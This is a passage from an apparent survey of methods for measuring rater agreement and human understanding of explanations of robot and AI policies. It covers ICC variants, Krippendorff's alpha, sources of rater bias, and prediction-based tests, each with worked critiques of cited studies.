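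ICC(2,1) = (MS_policies − MS_residual) / (MS_policies + (*k* − 1)MS_residual + (*k*/*n*)(MS_raters − MS_residual))

ICC(3,1) = (MS_policies − MS_residual) / (MS_policies + (*k* − 1)MS_residual)

ICC(2,*k*) = (MS_policies − MS_residual) / (MS_policies + (MS_raters − MS_residual)/*n*).

The top line is 2.9 each time. The bottom lines are 4.7, 3.9 and 3.5, so the coefficients are 0.62, 0.74 and 0.83.

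ICC(2,1) = 0.62 is the reliability of one rater's absolute score, when that rater is drawn from a larger pool of similar raters. It applies if a company plans to have one employee rate each new policy and to reject any policy that scores below 4. About 38% of the variance in such scores would come from differences between raters and from noise, which makes a fixed cut-off risky. For example, rater B would reject four of the five policies, while rater A would reject only two.

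ICC(3,1), which is 0.74 here, ignores differences in how severely the raters score. It is appropriate when one rater scores all the policies and the researcher only wants to know which are better, because taking one point off every score does not change the order. It does not justify comparing rater A's score for one policy with rater B's score for another. The gap between 0.62 and 0.74 shows that the raters use different standards.

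ICC(2,*k*) = 0.83 describes the average of three raters' scores. Averaging cancels some of the noise and the differences in severity between raters, so a study that reports only average scores can rely on this number. But it does not mean that individual raters agree, and with enough raters it will be high even when they hardly agree. If ICC(2,1) is *ρ*, the mean of *k* raters has an ICC of *kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). With an ICC(2,1) of 0.2, the average of twenty raters would also have an ICC of 0.83.

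All three coefficients also depend on which policies the researcher chose. Suppose the study had included only the best three, policies 3, 4 and 5, with the same scores as before. The residual mean square is still 0.333, but the mean square for policies falls from 3.233 to 0.333, so the numerator and all three ICCs become zero. Percentage agreement rises only from 20% to 22%. The ICCs fall because the three policies are too alike to tell apart given the noise in the raters' scores. Researchers who compare several competent explanations of the same policy can expect something similar.

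In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. They call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, and they apply these labels to the confidence interval. With only five policies, the 95% interval for the ICC(3,1) of 0.74 runs from about 0.23 to 0.97, or from poor to excellent.

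| Coefficient | Raters | Credit for near misses | Missing ratings | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two at a time | No | Leaves out the pair | 20% |
| Linear-weighted kappa | Two | Yes | Leaves out the item | 0.29 for each pair |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number | No | Needs equal numbers of ratings per item | −0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Any number | Yes | Allowed | 0.59 |
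| ICC(2,1) | Any number | Yes, assuming equal steps | Formula above needs a full table | 0.62 |

For a five-point interpretability scale with several raters, some of whom skip items, Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data is the natural choice. If every rater scores every item and the steps on the scale are roughly equal, intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) are more informative. Researchers can also report both.

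### Why Cronbach's alpha is no substitute

Papers on explanations often report Cronbach's alpha as their only evidence of reliability, although it normally measures consistency between questionnaire items rather than between raters. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports both alpha and the ICC for ratings of explanations unrelated to robots. Participants scored each explanation on five qualities, and Cronbach's alpha across the five was 0.88. The ICC for a single rater was low, and even the average of about 24 raters per explanation had only modest reliability.

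Some researchers apply Cronbach's formula to raters instead of items. For the three raters above, it gives (3.233 − 0.333)/3.233 = 0.90, the highest value any standard method gives for the table. B's severity doesn't affect this value, which describes the average of all three raters. Hayes and Krippendorff accept it as a measure of that average's reliability but reject it as a measure of agreement.

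### Seven experts rate explanations of predictive controllers

In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) asked experts to rate explanations of controllers for a greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and a chemical plant. These controllers use model predictive control; they are not robots and were not trained. At each step, the controller calculates how the system would develop under different plans, picks the best-scoring plan that keeps within certain limits, and carries out only that plan's first action. The explanation method, HCA, needs access to this calculation. Naagarajan and colleagues leave for future work the case of learned controllers that don't provide such access.

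HCA's explanations are causal. For example, when the greenhouse controller turned on the heating at 05:30, HCA's explanation was that the temperature would otherwise have dropped to 17.5°C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18°C. HCA finds these reasons by combining the controller's calculation with a map of the physics and patterns in past data, and checking what would have happened without the action. GPT-4o then puts the result into words.

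The seven experts were four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists. They rated explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, trust and usefulness while viewing the controller's planned course and its limits on screen. Each expert was meant to rate 26 scenarios, for a total of 182 sets of ratings. The paper reports only 155, so some were probably missing. The mean scores were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness.

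Naagarajan and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha on the greenhouse scenarios that the experts had in common. It was 0.26 for clarity, 0.12 for accuracy and 0.14 for trust. They call 0.26 moderate in their appendix but describe the agreement as low in their discussion. Elsewhere they write of "strong consensus" on clarity and cite the mean of 3.43, but a mean is not evidence of consensus. If half the experts gave a 5 and half gave a 2, the mean would be 3.5.

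The experts' agreement was low by Krippendorff's standards, which *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) summarises. An alpha of at least 0.80 is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower indicates poor agreement. The experts' alpha for the clarity of an explanation was 0.26, which means that their disagreement was 74% of what chance would produce. Their disagreement about accuracy was 88% of the chance level.

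These thresholds may be too strict for a study that uses only average ratings. If we treat alpha as a rough single-rater ICC, the average of seven experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.71 for clarity, 0.53 for trust and 0.49 for accuracy. The experts' average could help to sort clear explanations from unclear ones, but would be a poor guide to which were accurate.

Naagarajan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the experts' priorities. They argue that theorists value mathematical rigour, while practitioners want something simple that they can act on. This is plausible for clarity and usefulness, but it fits the accuracy ratings less well. Accuracy meant technical correctness, on which people with different priorities ought to be able to agree, yet it had the lowest alpha. If priorities explain the disagreement, engineers should also agree more with one another than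 with the psychologists. The paper does not report separate alphas for each group, and with only one mathematician and two psychologists, such alphas would be very uncertain.

A narrow range of items could also have contributed to the low alphas. If the experts rated only HCA's own explanations, as the description of the rating screen suggests, the explanations may have been too similar for anyone to rank consistently. The low alphas would then be weak evidence that the experts were poor judges. Including some deliberately poor explanations would have shown whether the experts could recognise a large difference in quality.

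The paper also claims that the experts agreed more on relative quality than on absolute scores. In a separate task, they chose between HCA's explanation and one from LIME or SHAP, two widely used methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. The table shows how often they chose HCA's explanation.

| Question | Against LIME | Against SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies the root cause? | 68% | 71% |
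| Which better accounts for the timing of the action? | 65% | 69% |
| Which would better support a decision in the control room? | 62% | 67% |

The shares are evidence that the group preferred HCA, but they do not measure agreement. If five experts always chose HCA and two always chose SHAP, HCA's share would be 71%, but two randomly chosen experts would agree only 52% of the time. If all seven chose HCA in the same 71% of scenarios and SHAP in the rest, HCA's share would still be 71%, but the experts would always agree. Naagarajan and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for the choices, so their claim remains untested. To test it, they would need to report how often pairs of experts made the same choice in the same scenario and how often each expert chose HCA.

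### Agreement on categories, quality and performance

People agree much better when they sort explanations into categories. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect from it for ten everyday actions. The pictured robots had no policy to explain. One researcher sorted all 1,800 answers with a written codebook, and another independently sorted 900 of them. For example, "The fridge was empty" went under perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" under desire. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 for the broader categories and 0.72 for the finer ones.

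Scoring the quality of an explanation is harder, even for people with relevant experience. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed ratings from a tournament in which people forecast political and economic events and explained their reasoning. Other forecasters who had already worked on the same questions used a shared checklist to rate the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5. The average kappa was 0.24 among 850 pairs of raters who had each scored at least 100 of the same explanations.

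When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the scores to two categories, 3 or below and above 3, the raters agreed 68.6% of the time but average kappa fell to 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. The organisers had shown raters only selected rationales, which may have narrowed the range of quality and lowered kappa further. Even so, the contrast with 0.74 suggests that agreement depends a good deal on the kind of question. Raters can check whether a sentence mentions something the robot perceived, but they must each decide what counts as "useful".

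Ratings of robots' performance can reach far higher agreement. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested policies for an endoscopic robot, and the outcome recorded during the trial matched an outside evaluator's verdict in all 546 scored videos (kappa = 1.00). When three raters timed the successful trials, the ICC for a single rater was 0.994 in one set of trials and 0.956 in another. Raters can also agree about quality. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts used a scale from 1 to 10 to score how well robots handled objects. The ICC(2,1) was 0.88, and the ICC for the average of all ten experts was 0.99. Robots are therefore not inherently hard to rate, but these results don't show that people would agree about how interpretable the robots' policies are.

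Reports of agreement on that question are hard to find. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used Cohen's kappa to check how consistently researchers sorted participants' own explanations of simulated robots' policies into five types, so it too measured agreement on categories rather than scores. No one seems to have published a count of how many studies of robot explanations omit an agreement coefficient. Publishing the full table of scores, with one row per item and one column per rater, would let readers calculate whichever coefficient suits their purpose.

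## Why raters disagree and where bias enters

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Seven experts who rated explanations of predictive controllers barely agreed on how accurate the explanations were. Some may have been stricter than others, some may have understood "accuracy" differently, and some may have been tired. Agreement coefficients also can't reveal errors that push every rater's scores in the same direction.

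### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose people rate the greeting robot's statement that it tried to talk to Person A because A was looking at it. Their scores could differ for four reasons:

- Severity: a strict rater gives the statement a 3 where others give it a 4, and marks down every other explanation by about as much.
- Different readings of the question: when asked whether the explanation is complete, one rater checks that it gives a reason, and another also looks for the threshold.
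- Different wants: a visitor likes the short sentence, while a technician wants the numbers behind it.
- Carelessness: a rater clicks 4 without reading.

Researchers who study data labelling have drawn up similar lists. One list reviewed in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also includes missing information, which matters here if raters see an explanation without the scene it refers to. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers. They warn that problems that look alike in the labels often need different remedies.

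### Separating the sources

A simple model writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + rater + item-by-rater + error.

The item term is how far above or below the average raters in general score this policy or explanation. The rater term is severity, meaning how harshly a rater scores overall. The item-by-rater term is one rater's particular liking or dislike for one item, and the error term is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same item again.

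In the earlier table of invented scores, the overall average was 3.27. Policy 1 averaged 1.27 points below that, and rater C's scores averaged 0.33 points above it. The model therefore predicts that C would give policy 1 a score of 3.27 − 1.27 + 0.33 = 2.33. C actually gave it a 3, which leaves 0.67 points for the last two terms.

The mean squares from the same table give the variance from each source. Differences between policies account for a variance of (3.233 − 0.333)/3 = 0.97 (62% of the total), differences in rater severity account for (1.667 − 0.333)/5 = 0.27 (17%), and the remaining variance is 0.33 (21%).

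The remaining 21% mixes item-by-rater differences with error, and no calculation can separate them when each rater scores each item once. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation in a larger design. To separate them, the raters would have to score the policies again later. If a rater's two scores differed by one point 40% of the time and otherwise matched, the error variance would be 0.4/2 = 0.20. That would leave 0.13 for item-by-rater differences.

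Averaging over *k* raters divides by *k* the variance due to severity, item-by-rater differences and error. With twelve raters like these instead of three, the error variance of a policy's average score would fall from 0.20 to 0.05. If every rater scores every item, severity does not affect comparisons.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics. Four raters scored 148 proposals submitted by teams, and the raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, but correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, so they ranked the teams somewhat similarly.

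Differences in severity distort comparisons when raters score different items. Suppose only rater A had scored policy 2 in the invented table, and only rater B had scored policy 3. Both policies would have received a 3, although both raters score policy 3 one point higher than policy 2.

| Source | Term in the model | Effect of averaging over more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Rater | Shrinks, and cancels out of comparisons if everyone rates everything |
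| Different readings of the question | Item-by-rater, or rater if one reading is stricter throughout | Shrinks, but the average mixes answers to different questions |
| Different wants | Item-by-rater | Shrinks, but the average conceals whom each explanation suits |
| Carelessness | Mostly error | Shrinks |
| Bias that all raters share | Item, or overall average | None |

Careless raters can add systematic as well as random error. Someone who rates every item 4 pulls the items' average ratings closer together, and recruiting more such people does not correct this.

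### Severity on an ordered scale

The sum above treats a strict rater as someone who takes the same number of points off everything. On a five-point scale this cannot be quite right, since nobody can take a point off a 1. A many-facet Rasch model avoids the problem by working with the odds of each step up the scale. In the form that Locoro, Golia and Falessi (2025), in *DRIVE-T*, give,

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ.

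*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*. For ratings of explanations, θ would be the quality of the explanation, β the difficulty of scoring well on the question, α the rater's severity, and τₖ the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*.

Suppose β is 0 and the four steps on a five-point scale have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For an explanation with a quality of 1, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 68% chance of giving a 4 or a 5, and an average score of 3.87. A rater with a severity of 1 has a 30% chance and an average of 3.00. For an excellent explanation with a quality of 4, the two raters' averages are 4.92 and 4.79. The same difference in severity lowers the average score by 0.87 points for the first explanation and 0.13 for the second. Someone using the simple sum would mistake this change in the gap for a disagreement about particular explanations.

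The model can also correct for rater severity when raters score different items, as long as enough items have raters in common. Adding a term for each item-rater pair shows whether a rater was unusually harsh on a particular item.

Locoro and colleagues applied the model to ratings from seven experts, who judged the difficulty of 44 questions about charts on a six-point scale. Every point had a stated meaning, so that a 1, for example, meant a 95% to 100% chance of a correct answer. Even so, the experts clearly differed in severity. The reliability of the differences between them was 0.84, and it would have been near 0 if the experts were interchangeable. They also had trouble telling "fairly difficult" from "very difficult", so the researchers merged the top two points, and the bottom two as well.

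The usual versions of the model treat each rater's severity as constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity can change during a session and can depend on who or what the rater is judging.

### Bias that raters share

Neither model can distinguish a bias that affects all raters equally from a real property of the item. Suppose the three raters had watched the robot crash under policy 2 and had each taken a point off the policy's interpretability score for that reason. The policy would be no harder to interpret, but the single-rater ICC would rise from 0.62 to 0.73 because the policies' scores would differ more. Harvey and colleagues note more generally that raters can agree while misunderstanding a concept in the same way.

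To find a shared bias, an experimenter has to vary its suspected cause. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) did this in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, using the simulated highway car described earlier. Some people saw a video that ended in a crash, and others saw one that ended at the finish line. The car's policy was a decision tree three questions deep, chosen from 200 that people had specified. It has the same form as a learned tree, but because it was not produced by training, the study is not direct evidence about learned policies.

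The 231 participants, recruited online, each received the tree, the program or one of the two texts. A template generated the first text from the tree, and the second was a simplified version with indentation. All four explanations contained the same information, so any difference between them came from the format. Participants first watched the one-minute video, which stayed available throughout. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They rated their confidence in each answer, then received the explanation and answered the same four questions again. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire on usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use the system, and trust.

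The main measure of prediction combined correctness with confidence:

score = Σ *c*ₐδₐ − Σ *c*_bδ_b.

The first sum covers the four answers given after the explanation, and the second covers those given before it. δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* runs from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". Someone who goes from a wrong answer at 0.6 to a right one at 0.8 gains 1.4 points. But someone who gives the same wrong answer twice, with confidence falling from 1 to 0.2, gains 0.8 points without predicting any better. The number of correct answers is therefore a useful check on the score.

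People given the tree got the most of the four questions right, an estimated 1.26 more than people given the simplified text and 1.14 more than people given the template text. Combined scores were 2.52 points higher with the tree, and 1.41 points higher with the program, than with the simplified text.

In the questionnaire, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, even though it helped them less than the tree did. They found the program harder to use than any other format and were more inclined to use the simplified text than the program. The format made no significant difference to trust. The preference for language over the tree was narrower than the paper's summary suggests, since the reported difference was only in the perceived usefulness of the simplified text.

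The less computer science experience people had, the better they predicted with the simplified text relative to the tree and the program. The text's advantage over the program in ratings also shrank with experience. These item-by-rater differences follow a known characteristic of the rater, so a larger sample would not remove them. The estimates are probably rough, because only 46 participants reported any experience and they rated it themselves.

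Seeing the car succeed improved participants' attitude but had no significant effect on perceived usefulness, ease of use, intention to use the system or the prediction score. Tambwekar and Gombolay thought it might also affect trust, but they based this on a test whose assumptions the trust data did not meet. The abstract's claim that watching a crash can affect the usefulness of an explanation is therefore stronger than the results support.

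It is also debatable whether the effect on attitude is a bias. For the attitude items, participants judged whether using "this explainable agent" was a good idea, a wise idea, a pleasant experience and an idea they liked. Someone who has just watched the agent crash has good reason to say no. The answer is misleading only if a researcher treats it as a judgment of the explanation. If all participants had watched the same crash, all the attitude scores would have been lower, and researchers could not have identified the reason from the data.

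### Believing that feedback helped

People may also overrate a policy that they helped to shape. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using an agent that collected coloured balls on a small grid and had to avoid lava. They trained six policies in advance by reinforcement learning, each with different preferences among the balls and a different aversion to lava.

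In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The computer then searched similar policies for the one that best matched all the corrections so far, and offered it as an update. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The instructions warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

The 280 participants were in four groups. One group was only told about the update, which took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the two policies on the board where they had given feedback, on a random board, or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. Solomon and colleagues call this last one salient contrast. They counted a choice as correct if the participant kept the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards.

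Updates often made the policy worse. In the group that got updates automatically, the new policy was better on the feedback board 74% of the time but better across all the boards only 65% of the time. When an update was harmful overall, people who watched the feedback board chose correctly in 42.0% of cases, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the salient contrast. Watching the feedback board was more useful for judging performance on that board. When an update was an improvement, 89.8% of choices were correct by that standard, compared with 77.7% with the salient contrast.

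Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor results on harmful updates to a default assumption that feedback helps. That is plausible, but people who watched the feedback board also had good reason to misjudge these updates, because the computer had picked the new policy for matching their corrections on that board. The new policy would therefore often have looked better there. The group with no demonstration could have revealed people's default assumption, but it was not given the choice to accept or reject an update.

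The salient contrast also has a practical problem, because the computer found the board with the largest difference in scores by using the same scoring formula that defined the correct choice. A designer with such a formula could have the computer reject harmful updates without asking anyone. Choosing boards on which the policies act most differently would not require the formula, but the experiment did not test that method.

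Satisfaction ratings would not have identified the better demonstration. They averaged 4.98 for the feedback board and 4.90 for the salient contrast, which was not a significant difference. People who saw the feedback board agreed more strongly that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. They were probably right, even though they were worse at rejecting harmful updates.

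### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Experts can disagree systematically even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions, after a 90-minute session in which they discussed the scales and practised on other examples.

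The pooled ICC was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of all three. Part of the disagreement came from differences in how strictly the psychiatrists scored, with averages of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The most lenient, A, gave a higher score than the strictest, C, in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%.

The largest gap was on whether an answer made the limits of a chatbot clear. Rater A averaged 3.82 and rater C averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. In a later interview, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

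The simple model would count nearly all of this gap as severity, because C scored almost every answer lower by a similar amount. But the gap arose because C read the question differently. The model's terms therefore describe only the pattern of the scores, and researchers still have to ask the raters what they meant.

Krippendorff's alpha for this scale was −0.20. Alpha can be negative just because some raters are consistently harsher than others. For example, three raters who gave every answer a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively would have an alpha of about −0.5, even though they never ranked two answers in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the single-rater ICC on the same scale was slightly positive, at 0.09, so if anything the psychiatrists ranked the answers weakly in the same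 order.

From the interviews, Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks. A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. They argue that the disagreement therefore reflects principle, not measurement error. The evidence for this is strong on the scale for a chatbot's limits, where C's rule almost fully explains the scores. It is weaker elsewhere, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have changed their own scores. There was also only one psychiatrist for each outlook.

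The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the two harm scales. It first says all eight scales run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but later says higher harm scores mean more harm. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues say C was strict about everything, which is true only if a 5 means more harm. If a 5 is best, C considered the answers unusually safe and was strict only about other qualities.

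### When expertise is the explanation for low agreement

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also consider their raters' disagreement systematic, but they have less evidence. Their Manifestation Unit Protocol stores facts about the parts of a neural network so that people can ask about them in ordinary language. They tested it on two image networks, neither of which controlled a robot. Nine people with different levels of expertise rated the resulting explanations on seven five-point scales, such as usefulness and coherence.

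The average ICC for a single rater was 0.07 for one network and 0.06 for the other. Chouman and colleagues attribute this low agreement to experts' stricter standards and argue that the raters agreed on relative quality.

Experts scored lower than beginners, by 0.41 points on average for the first network and 0.65 for the second. But these gaps are too small to account for most of the disagreement. For the first network, two raters gave the same score 32% of the time, differed by one point 46% of the time and by at least two points 22% of the time. The average squared difference between them was therefore at least 0.46 + 4 × 0.22 = 1.3. A constant gap of 0.41 contributes only 0.41² = 0.17, about an eighth of that. For the second network, the gap contributes about 30%.

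The raters were also within one point of each other in 78% and 76% of comparisons, which Chouman and colleagues call strong practical agreement. But the average scores were close to 4, and raters who mostly use the top three points of the scale will often be that close by chance. Two raters who chose 3, 4 or 5 at random, with probabilities of 25%, 40% and 35%, would be within one point of each other 82.5% of the time.

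The third reason rests on Kendall's *W*, which measures how similarly several people rank the same things. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they cancel out. Chouman and colleagues report 0.26 for the first network and 0.08 for the second as evidence that the raters agreed on which qualities were better or worse. With *m* raters, random rankings give an average *W* of 1/*m*, which is 0.11 for nine raters. The average correlation between two raters' rankings is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1). The first network's 0.26 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.17, which is weak but probably not due to chance alone. The second network's 0.08 is below the chance average and corresponds to a correlation of −0.03.

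The published averages do not show a common order either. Chouman and colleagues write that every group rated coherence and specificity highest and usefulness and trustworthiness lowest. But beginners who rated the second network put trustworthiness third of the seven qualities and coherence fifth. Even a perfect *W* would have shown only that people found the explanations more coherent than useful overall, not that they agreed on which explanations were better.

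Experts may still cause some of the disagreement by rating more strictly than beginners. Calculating the ICC(3,1), which excludes differences in severity, would test this directly, as would separate coefficients for beginners and experts. If all of these stayed near zero, expertise could not be the main cause.

### Remedies and their limits

The usual precautions reduce disagreement among raters or make it easier to interpret, but most don't address a bias that all raters share. Addressing a shared bias requires an experiment with different conditions or a check against what the robot does.

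A pilot round, in which a few raters score some items and compare their reasons, is an easy way to find out that they read a question differently, but it only helps if the researchers then rewrite the question. The psychiatrists had practised together and discussed their differences, but the scale on a chatbot's limits still combined whether the answer mentioned being an AI with whether it suggested professional help, and they weighed the two differently. Two separate questions would have been much easier to agree on.

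Anchor examples are sample explanations that already have scores. They give raters a common idea of what a 2 or a 4 looks like, so they should mainly reduce differences in how strictly raters score. Some of these differences will probably remain, since the chart experts were not equally strict even when every point on the scale was tied to a range of probabilities. Anchors also won't remove disagreement that arises because visitors and technicians want different explanations. If the examples reflect the researchers' own idea of a good explanation, all raters may learn the same bias from them.

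Blinding raters to the method behind an explanation prevents them from favouring a method they have heard of or helped to build, but they can still see the explanation's format, such as a tree or a paragraph. Blinding them to the robot's performance is difficult because they often need to watch the robot to judge whether the explanation fits. Researchers can end the clip before the outcome, or vary the outcome at random and report both results, as Tambwekar and Gombolay did.

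Each rater should see the items in a different random order. If everyone rates the items in the same order and becomes stricter towards the end of a session, the last explanations will look worse than they are. Random orders spread this effect over all the items, so it mostly averages out across raters, although each person's scores still contain it.

Reporting results by rater group can show that an explanation suits programmers and confuses everyone else, which an overall average hides. But the groups have to be large enough, because with nine raters spread over three levels of expertise, one unusually strict rater can make it look as if expertise affects the scores. Researchers should also define the groups before they see the scores, since there is nearly always some way to divide nine people that produces a difference. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook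 before they start rating. With several experts for each outlook, researchers could then check whether experts who share an outlook agree more closely.

Raters should record their scores independently before any discussion, and researchers should keep those scores. Discussion can correct plain mistakes, such as an overlooked sentence. But Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that some questions have no correct answer. Researchers can report scores from both before and after discussion, as long as they calculate agreement from the independent ones.

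## Testing understanding by prediction

Unlike a rating, a prediction test has a correct answer, so it can reveal a mistake that all participants share. If they all wrongly believe that a Pong agent tracks the ball, they will all fail a question about what it does when the opponent's paddle disappears. But a test measures understanding only on the questions it includes, and people can sometimes score well without understanding the agent.

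### What people predict

Researchers most often ask people to predict what the policy will do next, a task called forward simulation. For the greeting robot, a person would see a new scene with two visitors and say which one the robot will wave at. Gyevnar and Towers note that this test is easy to score and suits almost any policy. However, people can often guess the answer, and one action reveals little about a policy that takes thousands. If the robot chooses among very many movements, the researcher also has to give people a short list of options.

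Nigro and colleagues paused video clips just before their robot spoke and asked people to predict its decision. People had an explanation in one task, but in a later task they first had to predict without one, which tested whether they had learned the robot's habits. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, people marked a simulated robot's whole path across a new grid. A path shows more of what people believe than a single predicted decision does. The robot loses one point for every move, so someone who sends it two moves out of its way to avoid mud must think that mud takes away at least two points. A path is also harder to get right by guessing, because even a four-by-three grid has ten shortest routes between opposite corners.

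The answer key has to come from the policy being studied. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted a decision tree to a neural network that plays the video game Ms. Pacman, and asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four states. The researchers marked the answers against the tree, so the test measures how well people read the tree, not whether they could predict the network. Also, the printed tree begins with feature 13, but none of the four printed questions gives a value for that feature.

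A question about a stated change starts from a case people have already seen. Suppose the greeting robot waved at Person A, who scored 0.72, and not at Person B, who scored 0.38. People are then asked what the robot would have done if B's engagement had been 0.8. B would have scored 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the robot would have waved at B. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this counterfactual simulation. It directly tests whether people know which facts affect the policy's decisions, but only for the changes the researcher thought of. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that people could instead find a change themselves, by picking one from a list or by editing the scene until the action changes.

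Asking people to identify an agent's goal tests whether they understand its behavior over a longer period than asking them to predict its next move. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents on different rewards and asked people which reward a given agent was pursuing. This method requires a separate agent for each candidate goal. A person who knows the goal may still be unable to predict the next move, and an agent can collect its reward by following an unintended rule, as the Pong agents did when they followed the wrong object.

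Researchers can also ask people to identify the cause of a failure. The researcher shows a failed attempt, offers several possible causes, and checks the answer by changing each one and running the policy again. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) used a related test. They showed people a map on which simulated robots had failed to complete a task, explained which conditions were missing, and then asked about a second map. Using a second map prevents people from answering by repeating the explanation. Sometimes changing any one of several causes would have prevented the failure, so the researcher has to accept more than one answer.

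Finally, researchers can ask people to choose the better of two policies. Towers and colleagues describe an experiment by Septon and colleagues in which the agents' rewards ranged from sensible to irrational, and people picked the better agent from a random pair. This resembles a real decision about which robot to use. But people can choose correctly by noticing which agent does better, without understanding why. The boards on which they watch the agents can also mislead them, as the experiment on policy updates showed.

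### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can reveal the answer to the prediction question. A rater who reads "The robot will wave at A because A is looking at it" already has the answer when asked what the robot will do next. Less obvious cases are also common. For example, LIME's estimates of what each input contributed usually come with the predicted output. Hase and Bansal therefore had people study explanations of one set of cases and make predictions about another.

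Each type of question is unfair when the explanation already gives the answer. As Gyevnar and Towers point out, researchers can't fairly ask about the next action if the explanation names it, or about the goal if the explanation states it. Similarly, if the explanation says the robot would have waved at B if B had been looking at it, a fair test would ask about some other change, such as A moving further away.

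Explanations sometimes give away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a way to correct for this in explanations of language models. The method first checks whether someone who sees the explanation but not the input could tell what the output was. It then separately calculates how much the explanation improves predictions in cases that leak the output and in cases that do not, and averages the two results with equal weight.

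Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and that people predict 60% of outputs correctly without any explanation. With explanations, they get 95% right in the leaking cases and 55% in the others. The overall gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points, and the adjusted gain is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points. Both gains are positive even though the explanations that did not leak made predictions worse, so the two groups are worth reporting separately. A leak makes the test useless as evidence of understanding, but the explanation may still help a supervisor who wants to know what the robot is about to do.

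### Guessing and "I don't know"

With four equally likely options, blind guessing gets 25% right. If a person knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. A score of 53% therefore corresponds to knowing about 37% of the answers.

People rarely guess a robot's next action at random. If a robot goes straight ahead 70% of the time, someone who always answers "straight ahead" is right 70% of the time. People also guess that a robot will do whatever seems sensible, which works unless the robot does something foolish. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by balancing cases where their networks were right with cases where they were wrong. For a robot, the researcher can include states in which the policy acts oddly, or disguise familiar objects, as the grid experiment did with mud.

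The safest baseline is a group that answers the same questions without an explanation. Hase and Bansal instead tested each person twice, first after showing them examples without explanations and again after showing them the same examples with explanations. In the first test, people answered 63% of questions correctly for film reviews and 71% for income records, with two possible answers per question. Because people studied the same examples twice, practice could account for part of any gain in the second test. Testing a separate group that sees the examples twice without explanations would measure the effect of practice.

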